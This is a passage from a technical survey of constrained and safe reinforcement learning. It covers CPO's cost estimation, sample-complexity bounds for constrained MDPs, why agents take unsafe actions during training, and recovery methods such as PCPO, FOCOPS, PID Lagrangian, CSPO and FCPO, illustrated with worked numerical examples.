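Papers usually call this setting $\lambda$, but this report uses $\kappa$ to avoid confusion with the multiplier in CPO's update. At $\kappa=0$ only the first term remains. At $\kappa=1$ the network's predictions for later states cancel, leaving the recorded discounted cost minus the predicted value of the starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the problem, whereas $\kappa$ only affects how the algorithm estimates the answer.

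Achiam and colleagues used $\kappa=0.95$ for reward and tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for cost. The choice made no difference to the point agent, but a setting of 1, which relies on recorded costs alone, caused the unsafe steps by the ant and the humanoid. The researchers chose 0.5 for those two, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. At 0.5, the estimate ten steps ahead gets a weight of less than 0.1%, compared with 41% at 0.92 and 95% at 1. The ant therefore depended almost entirely on its value network for costs more than a few steps away. Adding predicted risk to the cost probably helped, because the current step's cost then included some of the future danger.

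Noise can make an estimated gradient too large, because random errors in its components add to its length whether they are positive or negative. Suppose the errors are typically three times the size of the true components. The squared length of the estimated gradient is then about ten times the true value. If the policy is over its limit and $H$ is the identity matrix, the shortest step that appears to remove the whole excess will remove only about a tenth of it. The rest of the movement goes in directions that seemed to affect the constraint only because of noise in that batch. Nine times as much data would make the errors about as large as the true components, and the step would still remove only half of the excess.

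*SB-TRPO* used recorded costs alone in its main experiments, the choice that had gone wrong for the 2017 ant. The choice makes more sense here because each update has to achieve a set share of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. If the estimated gradient is twice as long as it should be, the predicted and required reductions both double, so the step stays the same. CPO compares predicted reductions with a fixed gap, so the same error can change its step.

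With the share set at 75%, using recorded costs gave safer policies but lower rewards than generalised advantage estimation. Raising the share to 80% for generalised advantage estimation made the two about equal. Using recorded costs also removed the need to train value networks, which cut computation more than tenfold. *SB-TRPO* attributes part of the remaining unsafe behaviour, in its own results and those of other methods, to sparse costs and noisy gradients.

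### How many samples the theory requires

Theorists have studied how much data any algorithm needs to solve a constrained problem. Their answers depend heavily on whether the final policy is allowed to exceed the limit slightly.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) examines how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible policy's. The problems have $S$ states and $A$ actions, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm is not given the transition probabilities, but it can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action. The policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$ in the *relaxed* version of the problem, but not at all in the *strict* version.

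The strict version also depends on the slack $\zeta$ (zeta), which is the difference between the limit and the cost return of the safest policy:

$$\zeta=d-\min_\pi J_C(\pi).$$

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its second row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), which drops the assumption of a simulator. Without one, the agent has to play whole episodes of $H$ steps and can reach a state only through its own actions.

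| Setting | Small violation allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted returns (samples) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Whole episodes, no discounting (episodes) | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The relaxed bounds match the known bounds for problems with no cost limit, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If small violations are acceptable, a cost limit therefore doesn't increase the amount of data needed by more than these factors.

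Meeting the limit exactly is harder because the algorithm has to leave a margin for its own errors. Suppose that its cost estimates may be wrong by $\Delta$. To be sure of staying within $d$, it has to aim for $d-\Delta$. One way to do this is to take the best policy and, in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, use the safest policy instead. If the best policy was exactly at the limit, this lowers the average cost by exactly $\Delta$. But the safest policy may earn nothing, and the best one can earn up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss of reward can be as much as

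$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}.$$

To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, the cost estimates must be accurate to within $\Delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. With $N$ samples of each state-action pair, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)^3}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the strict bound.

With the 2017 discount factor of 0.995 and a limit of 10, the slack is 10 if some policy has no cost, as standing still inside the strip does in the Circle task. If the reward may be 2 below the best possible, the cost estimate then has to be accurate to 0.1 instead of 2. That is 20 times the accuracy, which takes 400 times the data. With a limit of 5, it takes 1,600 times the data. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, there is no slack, so the strict formula becomes infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

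Vaswani and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs about as many samples as the strict bound. Their proof constructs a set of problems that differ in a single transition probability and shows that an algorithm needs that many samples to tell them apart. Their own method doesn't need to know the slack $\zeta$ in advance, because it can use extra samples to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two.

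The same dependence on $1/\zeta^2$ appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which deals with long-run averages instead of discounted totals. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers problems with several limits, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which a policy can meet all of them at once, so one tight limit is enough to make the problem hard.

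### What "no violation" covers

The strict guarantee applies only to the final policy the algorithm returns. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is designed to underestimate the cost of actions the agent has rarely tried, so that the agent will try them and learn their effects. It offsets this by using a slightly lower cost limit, but individual policies can still exceed the real limit during training.

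The returned policy is also a mixture. Before each episode, it picks at random one of the policies used during training and follows it to the end. If half of these policies have an average cost of 0 and the other half 50, the mixture averages 25 and meets a limit of 25, even though half of its episodes follow a policy whose average cost is twice the limit. This satisfies a limit on average cost, but someone who reads "zero violation" might expect a stronger guarantee.

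### What the bounds mean for neural networks

The formulas are of little use for predicting how long a robot has to train. The point agent has $10^{11}$ state-action pairs and 50-step episodes. With an allowed error of 0.5, or 1% of the highest possible return, even Liu and colleagues' relaxed formula gives $5\times10^{16}$ episodes, which is 50 trillion updates at 1,000 episodes per batch.

The formula calls for so many samples because it treats every pair as unrelated to the others. A neural network that learns to turn back at one point near the edge of the strip will usually turn back at neighbouring points too, so it needs far fewer examples. But no theorem here guarantees that the network will generalise correctly, and it can be wrong about states the agent has never visited. Liu and colleagues do not analyse this kind of approximation. Their algorithm also searches for the best policy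 overall, whereas CPO improves its current policy in small steps and may stop at one that is only better than similar policies.

The argument about margins carries over because it doesn't depend on the number of states. In the noisy Safety Gym example, being 95% sure of meeting a limit of 25 took a margin of 12 with 30 episodes per update. If the safest policy the network can represent has a cost of 15, no policy can pass reliably with that much data. Reducing the margin to 5 would allow policies with costs up to 20, but each update would need about 173 episodes, or 173,000 steps.

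## Why training usually involves unsafe actions

Accurate cost estimates help an agent stay within its cost limit, but the limit itself allows some unsafe actions. An agent that knows nothing about its environment also has to learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. A bad starting policy and errors in the policy updates cause more unsafe actions.

### Unsafe actions within the limit

A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps and may cost 25 on average. Training for 10 million steps takes 10,000 episodes, so an agent can take

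$$10{,}000\times 25=250{,}000$$

unsafe steps without ever exceeding its limit. For a real robot that acts 20 times a second, this is about three and a half hours of unsafe behaviour. Doggo, which trains for 100 million steps, could take 2.5 million. These steps are not all separate accidents, because a robot that needs ten steps to cross a hazardous area incurs a cost of 10.

In the 2017 Gather task, the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode allowed about 333 bombs in each batch of 3,333 episodes. A report of zero violations, like the one in the first version of the VaR-CPO paper, therefore means only that the policies stayed within the designer's limit, and they may still have taken unsafe actions.

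A designer can lower the limit, even to zero. But a lower limit doesn't tell the agent which actions are unsafe.

### Finding out that an action is unsafe

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. Action A costs nothing and action B costs 1. The policy picks B with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so its expected cost is $p$, and the true slope of the cost with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. The agent doesn't know this and has to estimate the slope from a batch of episodes. If B makes up a share $f$ of the recorded choices, the policy gradient formula, with the batch's average cost as the baseline, gives

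$$\hat b=f(1-f).$$

When the batch contains no B, $f$ and the estimated slope are both zero. The agent has no evidence that B is unsafe, so the update does not make B less likely. When $p$ is 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no B.

Reward can lead the agent towards danger before it has incurred any cost. In the Circle task, the point agent earns more by moving outwards while still inside the safe strip. Until it first leaves the strip, every recorded cost is zero, so CPO calculates a cost gradient of zero and takes the same step as TRPO. The cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues used can't predict the first exit either, because the network that predicts unsafe states has no examples of them to learn from.

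A better algorithm could not avoid this problem without more information. In a second version of the two-action task, A has a cost of 1 and B has a cost of 0. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell the versions apart, so it must make its first choice with the same probabilities in both. If it picks A with probability $q$, its expected cost is $1-q$ in the original version and $q$ in the other. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the agent's first policy exceeds any limit below 0.5 in at least one version.

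An agent needs some experience of unsafe actions, or some information about them, to learn to avoid them, but it doesn't have to try every one. A neural network that has learned to avoid one wall may also avoid others that look similar.

### Forgetting a hazard

Suppose the agent has tried B, learned that it is costly and lowered its probability to 0.1%. Most batches of 100 episodes now contain no B, and in those batches the estimated slope is zero again. The policy's parameters still make B unlikely, but nothing in the new data keeps them that way. In a neural network, one set of parameters controls behaviour in many states, so an update that improves the agent's walking can also make B more likely. The cost value network can also lose its estimate of B's cost, because the algorithm keeps training it on recent episodes in which no cost occurred.

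The agent may then return to the hazard, incur the cost and learn to avoid it again. In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues called this cycle reinforcement learning's "Sisyphean curse".

*Model-free* methods learn without building a model that predicts how the environment will respond. Ray and colleagues argue that standard model-free methods without a replay buffer (a store of past experience for reuse) "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". CPO is one such method. Ray and colleagues therefore considered methods with a memory or a model especially promising.

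The argument matters most when the limit is strict or the hazard is rare. An agent exactly at Safety Gym's limit has about 750 unsafe steps to learn from in every batch of 30 episodes, but an agent that obeys a limit close to zero has almost none. "Must continually" is slightly too strong, though, because a policy can keep avoiding a hazard for a long time if no other update disturbs that behaviour. A replay buffer would preserve the evidence of past accidents, but the agent would still need to have at least one accident to learn from.

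### Starting over the limit

The initial policy is usually a network with random parameters, and it may violate the constraints. If it does, each recovery step can change the policy only as much as the trust region allows, and the agent has to run each intermediate policy to collect data, including those that still violate the constraints.

Suppose the first policy takes 60 unsafe steps per episode, the limit is 25, and each update removes 5. The agent runs seven policies, which take 60, 55 and so on down to 30 unsafe steps per episode, before it reaches the limit. If each policy runs for 30 episodes, the agent takes 9,450 unsafe steps, 4,200 more than the limit allows over those episodes.

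Some policies start within the limit only because the agent can't do much yet, like the ant in the 2017 experiments before it learned to run. Starting within the limit therefore gives little protection if the agent's abilities are about to change.

Surrogate error and noisy cost measurements can also push a feasible policy over its cost limit. Ray and colleagues concluded that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting its limit in nearly all the Safety Gym environments they tested.

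### When the agent underestimates cost

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues argue that random errors make CPO too bold more often than too cautious, because an algorithm that looks for low costs tends to pick actions whose costs it has underestimated. This bias would make the errors more harmful than if they were equally likely to go either way.

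An algorithm that selects the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate that cost, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8.

This explanation comes from methods that choose the action with the best estimated value. It applies less directly to CPO, because CPO's value network predicts the cost of the current policy and doesn't pick a minimum. But Gao and colleagues also measured the bias directly by comparing estimated costs with true ones, which they calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training, both for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method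 whose weight also depends on how fast cost is rising.

Their method, MICE, raises the estimated cost of states that resemble past dangers. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. For a new state $s$, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost,

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},$$

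where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$th stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten are identical to the new state, $c^I$ is about 3.2. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The algorithm normalises this number, multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and adds it to the recorded cost.

The weight goes up when the value network underestimates cost and down when the network overestimates it. After $n$ updates, the weight also includes a factor of $\gamma^n$, which the convergence proof relies on. The experiments use a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.99, so this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, and the extra protection fades as training goes on.

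Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with 10 million steps, six runs per method and a cost limit of 25. Four tasks were versions of Goal and Circle. In the other four, a robot had to run in a straight line without going too fast. On Goal and Circle, MICE broke the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher returns. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Gao and colleagues report the results as learning curves, without totals, so it isn't clear how many unsafe steps MICE prevented.

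Two further tests suggest that the improvement comes from adding cost in the right places. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also trained two cost networks and used the higher estimate, a standard remedy for underestimation. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and MICE was more accurate.

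MICE's memory holds only unsafe states that the agent has already visited, so it can make repeat visits less likely but can't prevent the first one unless someone fills the memory in advance. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this with existing data for tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

### Breaking the limit on purpose

Some algorithms accept extra violations early in training to learn faster. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a strict limit from the start can trap an agent in a poor solution. For example, a cautious robot may settle on a long detour around some obstacles. If it ignores the obstacles at first, it may find the direct route and then learn to follow it without hitting anything.

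Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, changes the cost advantages in CPO's constraint. In states that the agent reaches after an episode's cost has already passed the limit, it adds a term proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}V_C(s').$$

This exaggerates how much avoiding those states would reduce the policy's cost. An update that avoids some of them therefore appears to leave room under the cost limit, which the algorithm can use to pursue reward. The factor in front of $V_C$ is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, 1 when it is 0.5 and about 0.1 when it is 0.1. The algorithm lowers $\alpha$ towards zero during training, so the original limit gradually takes effect again.

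Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with unconstrained TRPO and three constrained methods, including CPO, on four simulated tasks. In one task, where a drone flies in a circle, ESB-CPO's return and cost were both high at first, close to TRPO's, and cost then fell gradually to the limit. Across the four tasks, ESB-CPO's return matched or beat that of the best other constrained method, and its cost ended at or very near the limit. Removing the extra allowance on two of the tasks reduced return considerably and cost slightly.

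These results suggest that a designer can improve performance by allowing unsafe actions early in training. In a simulator those actions harm nobody, so allowing them may be worthwhile. On a real robot, the early allowance would be hard to justify, since in these experiments it was much larger than the cost limit. The results also don't show that violations are necessary for good performance, because another method might find the direct route without them.

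### Learning without breaking the limit

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general. In safe exploration, every policy the agent uses while learning has to be safe, not just the final one. Theorists have shown that this is possible if the agent starts with a policy known to be safe.

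The simplest way to use such a policy is to run it most of the time. Suppose an episode can cost at most 10, the limit is 5 and the known policy costs 4. Nothing is known about a second policy, so the agent has to assume that it costs 10. If the agent runs the known policy with probability $\lambda$ and the unknown one otherwise, it meets the limit as long as

$$4\lambda+10(1-\lambda)\le5,$$

which means that $\lambda$ must be at least 5/6. The agent can therefore try the unknown policy in one episode out of six from the very beginning. If the data later show that the policy costs at most 7, the agent can run it in one episode out of three. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind to prove that an algorithm can avoid violations from the first episode onwards.

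"No violation" again means only that the expected cost stays within the limit, so the unknown policy could still do serious harm. The method also depends on the margin between the known policy's cost and the limit. If that cost and the limit were both zero, the agent could never try anything that might have a cost.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a more efficient method for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The algorithm keeps a margin of error for each action in each state, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times that action has been tried there. It adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated cost, which raises the estimate most for unfamiliar actions, and only considers policies that meet the limit under these cautious estimates. It also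 adds a multiple of the margin to the estimated reward, so that among these policies it favours those that explore.

At first the estimates are so cautious that even the known policy seems to break the limit. The agent then runs only that policy until it has enough data to consider others. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes in this opening phase is at most

$$\frac{H^4S^3A}{\min(m,m^2)},$$

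where $H$, $S$ and $A$ again count steps, states and actions, and $m$ is the margin between the known policy's cost and the limit. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, the formula gives 20 million episodes. Halving the margin makes it 80 million. The agent may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee clearly doesn't carry over to a robot with $10^{11}$ state-action pairs.

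With high probability, none of the policies that this algorithm runs exceeds the limit. The price is lost reward, both in the opening phase and afterwards, when the total loss compared with the best feasible policy grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3}{m}\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

over $K$ episodes. Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that any algorithm that keeps total violations growing more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes must lose more reward when the margin is small.

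### Without a known safe policy

If the agent knows that a safe policy exists but not what it is, the guarantees are weaker. A second algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues breaks the limit in its first episodes, but its total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can violate the limit only during an opening phase, when it estimates how the environment works.

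The total violation also depends on how researchers add it up across episodes. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' total, an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in another, so they count only the amounts above the limit.

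By this stricter count, Müller and colleagues proved that the total violation of their Lagrangian algorithm grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm can still break the limit while it learns. Standard Lagrangian methods lack this guarantee because their policies can keep alternating between being safer than necessary and breaking the limit. Müller and colleagues observed this in small test problems.

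### A safe policy on a real car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extended training that stays within the limit to robots with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, needs a safe but cautious policy to start from and a model of the environment with uncertainty estimates for its predictions.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the prediction is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the prediction is 7, the total of 11 exceeds the limit, so the agent follows the safe policy instead.

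The agent tries out risky behaviour inside the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the safe policy would have to step in. When that happens, the agent receives only the low return that the safe policy could be sure of earning, so it learns better behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch to the safe policy. As the model's uncertainty falls, its predictions become less pessimistic and the agent has more freedom.

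Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit with high probability. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate and that the environment changes smoothly. In the experiments, they estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which isn't guaranteed to be accurate. SOOPER nevertheless stayed within the limit on all the simulated tasks. They also trained it directly on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER kept to the limit throughout and ended with about twice the return of its starting policy, which came from a simulator.

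### How much danger the agent has to explore

An agent without a safe policy doesn't need to try every unsafe action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, studied a controller that follows a fixed policy but replaces any action it classifies as unsafe with the nearest one it classifies as safe. They proved that the controller only has to rule out the unsafe actions that are no farther from the policy's original action than the nearest safe action is, which they call the *critical set*.

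For example, suppose the fixed policy would choose an action of 0.6, and every action above 0.5 leads to failure. The nearest safe action is 0.1 away, so the agent has to learn that the actions between 0.5 and 0.7 are unsafe. It doesn't need to learn about 0.8, because it would choose 0.5 first. By following the fixed policy wherever it seems safe, the agent tests exactly the actions it needs to learn about.

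Massiani and colleagues tried this on a simple simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one action, starting from a cautious estimate of what was safe. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, the controller was safe from nearly every state from which failure was avoidable. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average, even though it had missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action. It failed four times during training, the last in episode 15.

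Constrained policy optimisation is harder because each update changes the policy, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues do not establish how much more exploration this requires.

Safe learning therefore requires unsafe actions when an agent starts from scratch, with no information about which actions are dangerous. This isn't true of constrained learning in general, because an agent that starts with a safe policy and cautious estimates can stay within its limit from the first episode. Avoiding every unsafe action would take still more knowledge of the hazards. Such knowledge can come from recorded data. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy on 2 million recorded steps. If such recordings contain accidents, the unsafe actions happened when the data was collected.

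## Choosing another update when the limit is broken

An agent that starts without a safe policy will probably break its cost limit during training. CPO may then move back and forth across the limit for many updates, and Lagrangian methods often exceed it by more before the cost comes back down. If the limit is very strict, the agent can take one recovery step after another and earn almost no reward. These problems have different causes, so a change to the update that fixes one may not help with the others.

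### Why cost swings about the limit

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's swings to noisy cost estimates and to a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the earlier two-parameter example, the constraint has no effect at a margin of 0.2, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO and raises cost by 0.126. The next update can use up the remaining 0.074, which puts the policy exactly at the limit by CPO's own estimates. If those estimates are too low, the policy is over the limit.

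CPO's ordinary updates and recovery steps return the policy only to the limit, so the next error can push it over again. This cycle can continue for the rest of training.

To measure the swings, Milosevic and colleagues use *cost regret*, which counts only the amounts above the limit, as Müller and colleagues' total does:

$$\sum_k\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

For successive policies that cost 15, 35, 15 and 35, with a limit of 25, it comes to 20.

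### Taking the reward step first

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, which Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues published in 2020, splits each update into two stages. It takes TRPO's step, ignoring cost, and then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the limit. (Papers abbreviate the name to PCPO, but a different algorithm from 2025, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, has the same initials.)

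In the example with a margin of 0.05, TRPO's step is $(0.126, 0.063)$ and the nearest point within the limit is $(0.05, 0.063)$. The predicted gain there is 0.163, compared with 0.232 for CPO, which uses the rest of the trust region to move the parameter that doesn't affect cost. But projection needs no separate recovery step. When the cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, projection gives $(-0.2, 0.063)$, which reaches the limit in one update if the linear prediction holds. That may be optimistic, because this step is about 0.21 long and the trust region's radius is 0.141.

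Later tests confirm that the method is cautious. On a task where a simulated ant has to run without breaking a speed limit, Milosevic and colleagues measured a cost regret of 251 for the method and 1,324 for CPO. But the method's return was only 1,710, compared with 3,107 for CPO. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports almost the same return for the method on this task, 1,729.

FOCOPS, short for *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, also dates from 2020. Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross designed it to avoid CPO's calculations with the matrix $H$. It starts by asking what the best new policy would be if the action probabilities in every state could take any values. A formula gives the answer:

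$$\pi'(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a policy picks each of two actions with probability 50%. The first has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.1, and the second has −0.2 and −0.1. With $\nu=1$ and $\lambda=0.7$, the probability of the first action rises to 57%. With $\nu=2$, reward and cost cancel and it stays at 50%. FOCOPS then trains the policy network to match these probabilities, using ordinary gradient steps.

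FOCOPS's update takes less computation than CPO's, but it assumes that the trust region contains a feasible policy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that FOCOPS has no good way to handle cases where it doesn't. FOCOPS also adjusts $\nu$ gradually instead of solving for it. In Milosevic and colleagues' tests, FOCOPS finished above Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit of 25 on five of eight tasks.

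### Making the penalty weight react sooner

Lagrangian methods, such as the one in the 2017 comparison, adjust the penalty weight $\nu$ after each batch. They work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, and researchers often combine them with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a 2017 successor to TRPO that doesn't need $H$. PPO clips the probability ratios in the surrogate, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so there is no benefit to moving an action's probability further than that in one update.

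Because $\nu$ is a running total of past excesses, it lags behind the cost, a weakness that showed when the 2017 ant learned to run. In the table below, cost rises above a limit of 25 and then falls back. The third column uses a learning rate of 0.035, which Belouadah and colleagues chose for PPO-Lagrangian. The last column adds 0.05 times the current excess and 0.05 times the latest rise in cost. Both coefficients are illustrative.

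| Update | Cost | $\nu$ from the running total | $\nu$ with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.58 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The running total is at its highest when the cost is already back at the limit. The policy therefore keeps giving up reward and cost keeps falling, until enough updates under the limit have brought $\nu$ down again. By then the weight may be too low to stop the next rise. With the extra terms, $\nu$ peaks when cost does. (In a real run the stronger early response would also have kept cost from rising so far.)

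The extra terms come from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method for keeping machinery at a set temperature or speed. Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied it to Lagrangian methods in 2020. Belouadah and colleagues found that, on seven of nine tasks, the PID version took fewer updates than PPO-Lagrangian to get back within the limit after breaking it. It did badly on some tasks where a robot steers towards targets. On PointGoal it earned a reward of 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

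*CSPO* presents another way to speed up the response. When a policy has an excess cost of $c$ and a cost gradient of $b$, the shortest change in the parameters that should remove the excess is

$$x=-\frac{c}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b.$$

If the gradient is steep, a short step is enough, and a long one would overshoot. If it is shallow, the policy has to move further. CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) therefore uses an effective weight of

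$$\nu+\frac{f\,c}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where $f$ is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. With an excess of 10 and $f=0.3$, the extra weight is 0.75 if the gradient has length 2, and 12 if it has length 0.5. The extra term disappears when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25, five runs each, 10 million steps per run and 20,000 steps per update. The table gives the average number of updates needed to return to the limit on four of the tasks. APPO is a Lagrangian method that adds a penalty on the square of the excess and does not scale that penalty by the gradient.

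| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 | 35.7 |

On PointGoal, CSPO took about 62,000 environment steps to recover, and FOCOPS took about 430,000. CSPO recovered fastest of the six methods on six of the nine tasks, and APPO did on the other three. Most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian therefore seems to come from reacting to the current excess at all, with a smaller benefit from scaling by the gradient.

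CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks, often with the highest return of any method that did so. But on HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, while C-TRPO, a trust-region method, earned 2,749 at about the same constraint cost. Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO averaged 123 per run and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 122.

The method depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient. If noise makes the estimated gradient too long, the correction is too weak. Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the scaling factor to reduce such errors. They also had to choose $f$ by type of task, using 0.85 for running and 0.3 for steering. An automatic rule that raised $f$ with the size of the violation controlled cost about as well, but did not consistently produce more reward.

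### Penalising only the excess

The fixed penalty from the ant's Circle task charged the agent for every unit of cost, so its weight had to be exactly right. A penalty on the excess alone is more forgiving. The update then maximises

$$L(\pi')-\sigma\max\big(0,\;L_C(\pi')-d\big),$$

and any $\sigma$ above a certain threshold gives the same answer as the constrained problem. In the two-parameter example with a margin of 0.05, the threshold is the multiplier that CPO calculated, 1.62. With $\sigma=1$, the best step is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which goes over the limit by 0.05. With $\sigma=2$ or $\sigma=20$, the best step stops exactly at the limit.

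P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization), published in 2022 by Linrui Zhang and colleagues, combines this penalty with PPO's clipped ratios. According to *SB-TRPO*, P3O raises the penalty weight steadily to a fixed maximum. The threshold isn't known beforehand, so the designer has a reason to choose a large maximum. But a large weight magnifies errors in the cost gradient whenever the policy seems to be over the limit, and the agent may learn to stay far below the limit. When Sun and colleagues tested P3O on PointGoal, its return was 0.8, compared with 20.0 for CPO.

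Sun and colleagues' own method, Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), is meant for policies that start over the limit. It gives each constraint a slack variable $\xi$, which makes up the difference between the predicted cost and the limit:

$$L_C(\pi')-d+\xi=0.$$

A positive $\xi$ is unused allowance and carries no penalty, while a negative $\xi$ is an excess, for which the algorithm subtracts $\sigma$ per unit. Since $\xi$ can take any value, every policy satisfies the equation. The update therefore always has a solution, and the algorithm needs no separate recovery step.

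To find the solution, FCPO alternates between improving the policy, recalculating $\xi$ and adjusting a weight $\nu$. Substituting the best $\xi$ into the formula for the weight gives

$$\nu\;\leftarrow\;\min\Big(\sigma,\;\max\big(0,\;\nu+\rho\,(L_C(\pi')-d)\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that sets the speed of adjustment. This is an ordinary Lagrangian weight with a ceiling of $\sigma$. The important difference is that FCPO adjusts it several times on each batch, using predicted costs, and doesn't have to wait for new episodes.

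Sun and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the algorithm never increases the total violation from one update to the next, whatever policy it starts from. That version includes the worst-case error terms from CPO's theory, which would make the steps very small. The practical algorithm replaces those terms with a trust region and PPO's clipping, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

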